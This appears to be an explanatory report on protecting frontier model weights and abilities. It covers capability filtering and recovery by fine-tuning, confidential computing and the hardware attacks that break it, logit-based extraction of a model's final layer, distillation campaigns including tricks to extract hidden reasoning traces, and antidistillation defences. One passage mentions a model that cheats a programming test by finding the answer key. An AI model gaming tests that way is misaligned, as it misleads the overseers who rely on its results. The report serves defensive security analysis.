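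*No More, No Less* (2026) applies the principle of least privilege inside the model. Its control system limits which of the model's internal computations are available for a request, and an operator can set the limit for each user and reverse it later. This method could help a company that runs the model itself, but it would offer little protection if the weights became public, because it does not change them.

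### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is the best-known case of a developer deliberately leaving dangerous data out of a powerful open model. This genome model learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the "letters" of the genetic code, from all domains of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made the model worse at predicting the sequences of human viruses and at related tasks.

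Two studies in 2025 tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses of the excluded kind and also looked for useful information in its internal activity. Part of the missing ability returned. Princeton CITP's article about the project, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, concludes that relevant knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers even when its outputs suggest otherwise. This is plausible because viruses share much of their biology with the cells they infect, and Evo 2 was trained on plenty of cellular DNA.

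Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning. But as Maiwald and colleagues point out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed if its developers had trained it on the excluded viruses. Fine-tuning may therefore have restored nearly all of the lost ability or only a little of it.

Maiwald and colleagues made the comparison in a related kind of model. They trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available data and some without viral proteins. At the largest size, filtering clearly reduced performance on viral proteins and hardly affected performance on others. In one task, the models predicted how a mutation changes a protein's function. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much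 as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. The 36 per cent figure is uncertain, with a range of 13 to 60 per cent, and most of the lost performance was on a single family, the retroviruses.

Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. The models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but that would matter little to someone who only wanted to use them on viral proteins.

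Recovery took three to six times as much computing at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million, so the computing needed for a far larger model might become a real obstacle. But the evidence is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a bigger share of their original training to recover, while Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. One possible reason is that Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount.

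To recover the filtered capability easily, an attacker also needs the missing data and the skill to fine-tune a model. Most of the relevant protein data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help with the technical work, and concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. A capable coding agent could shorten that delay.

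One of Maiwald and colleagues' results does favour restricting the data itself. When they removed only some virus families from the data, performance fell mostly on those families, so what a model had learned about one virus did not transfer easily to others. If a laboratory discovered a dangerous new virus and shared its sequence only with vetted researchers, public models might remain relatively poor at working with it. Restricting access would not help with the many sequences already online.

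### Can harmful skill be separated from useful skill?

A subject is easiest to leave out of a model when its facts are specific and appear in recognisable places. Viral proteins nearly meet this condition, because public databases label them by species. Computer security is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. A programmer checking that a program handles long inputs safely is looking for the same mistake an attacker would exploit. A model can learn to recognise that mistake from millions of harmless bug fixes.

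While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity abilities, that is, to lower them without lowering its other abilities. It released the model in April 2026, shortly after announcing that it would keep Mythos Preview from the public. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz judged the model about as skilled at cybersecurity as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although it had improved overall.

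This result is consistent with partial success, since better programmers usually make better hackers. But hacking skill might have stayed level for other reasons, such as a lack of relevant training examples. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the reduction could show how much the experiment achieved. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with separate cybersecurity safeguards.

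According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 outperformed Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks without specific training for them, probably because it was more capable in general. SecurityWeek reported that Opus 5 found software flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5 but was far worse at turning them into working attacks.

Finding flaws may therefore come almost automatically with skill at reading code, while writing exploits may depend more on specific practice. If so, a developer could limit the more dangerous skill, exploit writing, by not training for it. Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 cannot settle this, because Mythos 5 is also more capable in general and might write better exploits for that reason. The gap also might not last, since an attacker with Opus 5's weights could supply the missing practice by fine-tuning, and a later model might close the gap through general improvement alone. Anthropic's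 classifiers still block exploit writing and penetration testing in Opus 5.

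## Can model weights run on machines the developer does not control?

Many customers want a capable model on computers they control. Banks and hospitals may have to keep their records on their own premises, and governments want confidential files to stay inside their borders. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its design for such installations adds that heavy users want predictable costs rather than per-request charges. Developers also run models in rented data centres abroad, if export rules on weights allow it, and on phones, where a small model can work without a connection.

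Some companies now offer a way for developers to deliver encrypted weights that only a sealed part of the customer's computer can decrypt. This is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customer's data, whereas a cloud service protects only the weights and open weights protect only the data.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encryption protects model weights while they are stored on a disk or sent across a network. But to answer a question, a computer has to multiply numbers from the prompt by the weights, and it needs the decrypted weights to do that. A bank that runs the model on its own machines therefore needs the decryption key, and with the key it can copy the weights.

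Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted. It is not yet practical at the scale and speed that AI models need, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs.

Makers of phone apps faced this problem early. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) examined 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app stores. Of the apps that used machine learning, 41 per cent did not protect their models at all. The researchers still extracted models from 66 per cent of the apps that did, using fairly simple tools to inspect the apps as they ran. Most of these were small commercial models for jobs such as recognising faces or reading bank cards, so the losses were mainly financial, but the same weakness in a model like Mythos would be far more dangerous.

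### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a part of the machine that its owner cannot read. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same sequence:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the customer's data centre.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed section that works like a separate computer. The processor encrypts its memory and switches off the debugging features that would let administrators watch the programs inside.
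3. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software that has started and signs it with a secret key held in the chip. This signed proof is called attestation. The graphics chip, which does most of a model's computing, supplies a proof of its own.
4. A key server compares the fingerprints with a list that the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
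5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the graphics chip through an encrypted channel. They are readable only in the protected memory of the two chips.

Prompts and answers can travel through the same protected route, so the developer doesn't see the customer's data and the customer doesn't see the weights. The customer can still switch the machine off or cut its network connection.

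The extra encryption slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on a version of Qwen 3.5 with 397 billion parameters. Tokens produced per second fell by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, depending on the length of the requests and how many arrived at once. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98 per cent of normal performance is near the better end of that range.

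Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. If the approved program has a bug, it could send out the weights along with its answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want everyone involved to be able to inspect the source code and check that the finished program matches it, for example by building it separately and comparing the results. The developer must also remove old versions from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker could run an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to steal the weights.

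Attackers could also target the key server. A cloud provider's key service may be the easiest option for developers, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change one rule and decrypt the weights. A developer that runs its own key server avoids this risk but has to build a secure one.

Confidential computing also makes it harder to supervise users. In NVIDIA's design, the developer never sees the prompts, so it cannot look for patterns of misuse, and a hostile customer could try jailbreaks in private for months. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) suggests a remedy in which the sealed software runs the model only after a safety classifier approves the request. The customer could not remove the classifier without failing attestation, but could still search for ways to fool it.

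### Anthropic's plan and the 2026 deployments

In June 2025, Anthropic described its system as early work. Some of the chips it used did not fully support confidential computing, so it proposed putting a small program called a loader in a separate virtual machine. Only the loader could decrypt the weights and pass them to the chips. The loader would accept only programs that several engineers had reviewed and a secure server had signed. Most of the remaining software could change often without endangering the weights.

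This design would protect the weights even if an intruder controlled most of the software around the loader. It would not protect them from the owner of the building that houses the machines, and Anthropic said it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

Google offers its Gemini models inside customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview that used its Blackwell chips with confidential computing, which The Paypers described as protecting both the customer's prompts and the owner of the model. *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in July Google offered Indian companies and public bodies an installation whose supporting services need no connection to the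 public internet. A machine without that connection can't consult a key server at Google, so it would have to get its key from equipment on the customer's premises. Google would also find it harder to notice misuse or withdraw access.

Apple has used similar technology to put its own software on another company's machines. Its Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI tasks too heavy for a phone, ran only in Apple's data centres until 2026. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that Apple began moving some of this work to Google Cloud that June. Apple's main aim is to protect users' data, but it also controls which software can run. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For components that could leak users' data, it requires proofs that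 trace back to at least two independent vendors.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, uses confidential computing to keep customers' prompts private in its Model Vault service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, September 2026) reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read the prompts. This protects the customer, whereas a developer that delivers weights to a customer needs protection against theft by that customer.

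OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for that second problem in September. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer list the conditions a machine must meet before decrypting the weights, and refuse further access if the conditions change. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the public version is a preview. Its 91 tests use simulated evidence and a placeholder key, so they check the standard's logic but not the security of any real machine. OPAQUE has also run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

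### Three cheap physical attacks

In autumn 2025, researchers announced three attacks on the processors these systems use. Each attack requires physical access to the server, because the attacker has to place a small device between the processor and its memory chips.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Type of memory | What the researchers broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
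| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel's SGX protection, including its attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer type | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX, and signing keys in a virtual machine protected by AMD |

The processors all produce the same output whenever they encrypt the same data for the same place in memory, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repetitions. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier consumer chips did not have this weakness, and that Intel changed its method to protect much more memory at once.

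KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the Battering RAM attack with the University of Birmingham, warns that maintenance staff with limited access to a server could carry it out without a trace. Another attack, WireTap, targets the keys that chips use to sign attestations. Its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine protected hardware while reading the data inside.

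TEE.fail extended this result to newer servers. Chuang and colleagues could use an attestation key taken from a fully updated Intel machine to certify that a program was running in a sealed virtual machine when it was not. They also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an attestation from a different computer, and ran AI software with no protection.

The researchers defeated the check on NVIDIA's chip without breaking into the chip itself, and they did not report stealing a model's weights. But if a key server relied on the forged proof, it would send the key to an unprotected machine, whose owner could decrypt and copy the weights. An earlier attack from 2024, HyperTheft, did extract model weights by observing encrypted memory, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

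The low prices do not include the expertise and time the attacks took. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Even so, Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, whereas an earlier study had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its technology was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not correct the encryption on existing processors with an update. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* also lists physical attacks among the dangers its design does not cover.

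Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious operator read and change the protected memory of AMD servers and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time. AMD has issued patches, so a key server can defend against this attack by refusing machines with older firmware. But AMD published its guidance eight months after the researchers reported the flaw, and a hostile operator who found it independently could have used it during that time.

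### When the owner is the adversary

The chip makers' answer is reasonable for a developer that rents servers from a large cloud company. Such a company has guards and cameras, and it would lose a lot of business if customers learned that it had tampered with their machines. Confidential computing then protects the weights from thousands of administrators and from network intruders, but not from the much smaller group of people with physical access.

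Model weights are much less secure when the customer who might steal them owns the building where they run. The customer can open its own servers at any time, and the developer would probably never know. A bank has little reason to try, because it answers to regulators and has a valuable contract to lose. An intelligence service might try, since the equipment needed costs about $1,000 and a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

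Developers can make forged attestations harder to use. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Apple keeps a record of Google's machines, which serves a similar purpose, and requires proofs from two vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough. These measures would stop someone from using a stolen key on an unknown computer, but would not help much if the developer had approved a machine in the adversary's own data centre.

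OPAQUE acknowledges that an attacker who extracts a chip's key can produce signatures that look the same as the chip's own. Its standard lets a developer stop issuing decryption keys to a suspicious customer, but that customer may already have a decrypted copy of the weights.

Researchers also know less about the security of graphics chips than about that of ordinary processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of NVIDIA's confidential computing system, found it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. For now, a developer has good reason to place valuable weights in a well-run cloud that uses confidential computing, but much less reason to send them to a customer it suspects of wanting to steal them.

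### Keeping back part of the model

A developer could also give a customer most of a model and withhold a few layers. A language model processes text through dozens of layers, each working on the results of the one before. If some are missing, the rest produce nonsense. The customer could do most of the computing on its own graphics chips, while the withheld layers run in protected hardware or on the developer's server.

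Protecting only the most sensitive part of a model was attractive when only ordinary processors had protected areas, because it was expected to avoid most of the slowdown from running the whole model in one. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) puts that slowdown at up to 50 times.

A customer can study the layers it has, compare the model's inputs with its answers, and then train substitutes for the missing layers until the whole model behaves like the original. This takes far less computing than training a new model because the files already contain most of the results of training. DialoGPT's users exploited a simpler version of this weakness when they replaced its missing code.

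Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of splitting models and found that attackers could recover much more than the designers had believed. The best place to make the split also varied between models and datasets, so a developer could not rely on one rule. The team proposed starting with a public model and training a small private addition that stays in protected hardware, so that the exposed part gives an attacker only what was already public. This method gave as much protection as sealing the whole model and added less than a tenth of the delay of earlier splits, but it cannot protect a frontier model that is secret throughout.

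*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (2024) studied language models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters. With only the last layer withheld, an attacker could use the model's answers to train a replacement that worked about as well. Withholding the same number of early layers protected the model better. Withholding more layers made the model harder to copy but gave customers less freedom to adapt it.

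Keeping the missing layers on the developer's server slows the model down. A model writes one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the layers, including those on the server. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the model can write at most 20 tokens a second, and a 500-token answer takes at least 25 seconds. The developer can count requests and cut the customer off, which is an advantage over sealed hardware. However, the customer cannot work offline and may reveal its data through the numbers it sends to the server.

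Modern graphics chips have weakened the case for splitting a model to save time. If sealing the whole model slows it by less than 8 per cent, as in NVIDIA's tests, developers have little reason to leave most of the layers exposed. A split could still be useful as a second barrier, because someone who defeated the protections on the customer's hardware would not find the layers kept on the developer's server.

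### RAND's five security levels

How much protection weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, sets out five security levels that many developers and policymakers now use. Each level should withstand a stronger kind of attacker than the one before, and the report gives a rough budget for each kind of attacker.

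| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

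RAND recommends SL4 or SL5 for models whose theft could be very dangerous. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND strongly advises using confidential computing at these levels where available. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must be created and kept inside the sealed environment, and auditors must have checked the software. At SL5, the developer should also employ experts to look for unknown flaws.

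Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what their protections cover, so their server processors alone do not meet the first of these requirements. A developer using them would also need guarded buildings, tamper-resistant equipment and careful checks on staff, and a customer that might steal the weights cannot be trusted to provide any of these.

Outsiders have only indirect evidence of how secure the leading developers are. Anthropic strengthened its security when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, mainly against criminals and other attackers without the resources of a leading state. It later warned that a well-funded state might reach Fable 5's unprotected biology abilities, which suggests that it had not achieved SL5. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for some dangerous abilities and SL4 for a model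 that could fully automate AI research. These targets do not show what the company has achieved.

### Slowing the theft

A developer can also take advantage of the size of the files. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A model with a trillion parameters fills 1 terabyte if each takes up one byte. If the developer limits all traffic leaving its servers to 10 megabits a second, copying the model takes about nine days:

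8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds ≈ 9.3 days

The limit need not inconvenience users, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a group of servers that writes 10,000 tokens a second sends out 0.32 megabits a second. The developer could therefore lower the limit to 1 megabit a second, about three times what that traffic needs. Copying the weights would then take about 93 days. Services that produce images or video would need much higher limits.

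Thieves could halve the time needed to copy the weights by compressing each parameter from eight bits to four, though this might make the model slightly worse. If the developer applied the 10-megabit limit to each server separately, thieves could use ten servers and finish in less than a day. The limit therefore has to cover all routes out combined. It also doesn't stop an insider who can carry away a disk, which is one reason companies restrict their own staff's access.

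The delay is useful only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Anthropic introduced early limits of this kind in May 2025, along with monitoring for unusual traffic, and later suggested adding another limit on the servers that hold decrypted weights.

On a customer's premises, having the sealed software limit outgoing data could slow a leak caused by a bug. It would not stop an owner who had broken the hardware protection, because they could copy the weights to another machine in the room without using the limited connection.

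## What do a model's answers reveal about the model?

A model's answers can reveal some of what its weights contain, even if the developer keeps the weights secure. Outsiders have worked out exact facts about a model's internal structure from the scores behind its answers. They have also trained their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation.

### What token scores give away

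Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token. The text shows only the chosen token, while the scores also show how likely every other token was. GPT-4 produced about 100,000 scores for each token of text.

The model calculates these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Suppose a toy model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five words. It turns a prompt into two internal numbers, *a* and *b*, and its final layer calculates the five scores as *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and 2*a* + *b*.

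| Prompt | Internal numbers (hidden) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7 |
| Second | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| Third | 2, −1 | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |

Someone who sees only the scores can notice that the third list is the first minus the second. Any further list will also be a mixture of the first two. Each list is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie in the same two-dimensional plane. After enough answers, the outsider knows that the model's width is 2. The plane also reveals most of the information about the final layer's weights, although the outsider cannot tell whether the model works with *a* and *b* or with, say, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*.

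Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Because computers round numbers, they looked for the point where new answers added only rounding errors. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they needed slightly more than 2,048 lists of scores. They estimated the width nearly perfectly for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

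The researchers knew of no commercial service that provided complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bonus, called a logit bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a large bonus, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that normally scored highest. If a token with a bonus of 20 came out 12 points above that top token, its real score was 8 points below it. They could reconstruct the whole list by repeating this with other tokens.

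| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed that the widths were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models.

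OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the logit bias, adding noise to the scores, or refusing requests that used both the bias and the probabilities, since the attack cost about ten times as much without that combination. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers could still recover each score in about four requests by adjusting the bias until a different token won. But removing the logit bias also takes it away from honest programmers, who use it, for example, to make a model keep to a fixed format.

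The attack showed that a service could leak exact weights, but only those of the model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers and no immediate practical harm from leaking the last one. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theft of whole models through queries, but its analysis is theoretical and starts from much simpler models than the ones companies sell.

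### The distillation campaigns

A distiller collects a stronger model's answers to many prompts and trains a weaker model to imitate them, which doesn't require the stronger model's exact weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's cheap R1 model, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not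 sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google also published an account of such attempts in early 2026. In April, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began sharing data about them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

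The campaigns continued on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) named seven Chinese companies in a September report and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Method alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the exchanges |
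| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with customers who used certain coding tools |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected Claude's reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its customers' saved sessions through Claude |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors and that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company.

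DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to the February accusations when Fox News published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's researchers had disputed the 2025 accusation. Alibaba did not respond in June to the state-run Global Times, which quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's foreign ministry dismissed similar claims by the American government as groundless, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

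Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's account, because only Anthropic and its partners have the traffic records. The company traced the campaigns through internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is a reasonable way to identify a customer, but much weaker evidence of what the customer did with the answers.

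It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it was trained on another model's outputs, as the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3. An analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers. This fits the accusation, but it could also result from training on Claude transcripts posted online. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations.

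NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) repeats the claim about Fable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the claim little support. It says that only one distillation case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and it attributes the attempt on Fable that it describes to Zhipu. Moonshot also had just over five weeks between Fable's release on 9 June and K3's on 16 July. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was on sale by then.

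### How much ability does copying transfer?

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the Chinese companies' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that Anthropic could not measure them precisely. A precise measurement would require comparing each company's model with an otherwise identical one trained without Claude's answers. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can greatly improve coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but its September report gives no figures for the improvement.

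In a small-scale study, Javaheri and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Models almost always improved more through reinforcement learning than through distillation on the same mathematics questions. Models trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning did best.

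This is probably because distillation makes it more likely that at least one of many attempts will be right, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to strengthen. A company that copies Claude therefore gets a head start but still needs a lot of computing power to make full use of it. The researchers tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so their results show how copying could help a large company, but not how much it did.

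A model distilled from another model's answers is unlikely to have the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful in every field. If that is right, a classifier that blocks dangerous subjects cannot stop a copier from acquiring much of the skill needed for such work.

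### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is especially valuable to anyone trying to copy the model, because they can train another model on the steps as well as the result. The main services for Claude, GPT and Gemini therefore show users a summary of the trace instead.

Users who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can't check the full working. If an assistant recommends the wrong contract clause, a lawyer may not be able to tell whether the assistant misread the document or made a bad assumption. Outside safety researchers also lose evidence. If a model passes a programming test by finding the answer key, the summary may include only that it "reviewed the files". The full trace might reveal the cheating, but only the developer can read it.

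Hidden reasoning traces have also leaked. Claude's API returns a coded reference to the reasoning, which lets the model continue its earlier work in the next request. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction trick, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began stopping new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning, which had been a common way to extract it.

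Someone copying a model may not need its original reasoning trace. A reconstruction that differs from the original will do if it is equally useful for training. Javaheri and colleagues gave a weak model the summary and final answer, asked it to fill in the missing steps, and trained a student model on these reconstructions. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on full traces. They also used the method to copy reasoning ability from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

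This is a serious problem for summaries as a defence, at least for mathematics, where a few key steps make the rest easy to fill in. To reveal less, a developer would also have to shorten the answers, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, as does a company that wants to train a model on proofs.

### Answers designed to spoil a copy

Instead of hiding the reasoning, a developer could show a version that is harmful to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method changes which tokens the original model, called the teacher, chooses as it writes:

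1. The developer takes a small model as a stand-in for the copier's. It makes a second version of the stand-in, with weights nudged slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. Whenever the teacher is about to write a token, both versions of the stand-in also calculate how likely each token is.
3. The software favours tokens that the worsened version finds more likely than the original stand-in does. A student that learns to write these tokens should move in the same harmful direction.

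The adjusted score for a token *x* is:

log *p*<sub>teacher</sub>(*x*)/τ + λ[log *p*<sub>worsened</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>stand-in</sub>(*x*)]/ε

Here *p* is the probability that each model assigns to the token, τ sets how random the teacher's choices are, and ε is the size of the nudge. The developer can raise λ to damage the copy more, but this also makes the teacher's own answers worse.

In one test, the teacher still got 70 per cent of its answers right, but training on its traces made the student worse. When Savani and colleagues tried to do the same damage only by making the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy fell to 20 per cent. The student and the stand-in came from different model families, which matters because a developer will not usually know what model a copier is training.

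The altered traces are often unpleasant to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports broken grammar, nonsense words and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language partway through answering an English question, even though the final answer was correct. A test that checks only final answers would miss this damage, but a user trying to follow the reasoning would notice it. A copier could notice it too and throw the spoiled traces away.

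Newer methods try to keep the text readable. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) changes the reasoning only after the model has finished its answer, so the changes cannot make the answer wrong. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace while trying to keep all its information. It exploits the fact that reasoning traces often contain self-talk that gives readers little information.

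Most researchers have tested such defences immediately after distillation, but a real copier would probably continue training. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling and then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. At settings that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10 and 30 per cent, students trained on the spoiled traces almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. They also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled traces had still helped the copier. Only a setting that cut the teacher's accuracy by 86 per cent did lasting damage, and that would leave the teacher too inaccurate to sell. The student in this test was small, with 0.5 billion parameters. Newer methods might withstand further training better, but their designers still need to show this.

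The American agencies nonetheless recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Only suspected copiers would get the altered answers, but any honest customers among them would be treated like the AI researchers whose answers Anthropic secretly weakened when it launched Fable.

### Telling a copier from a heavy customer

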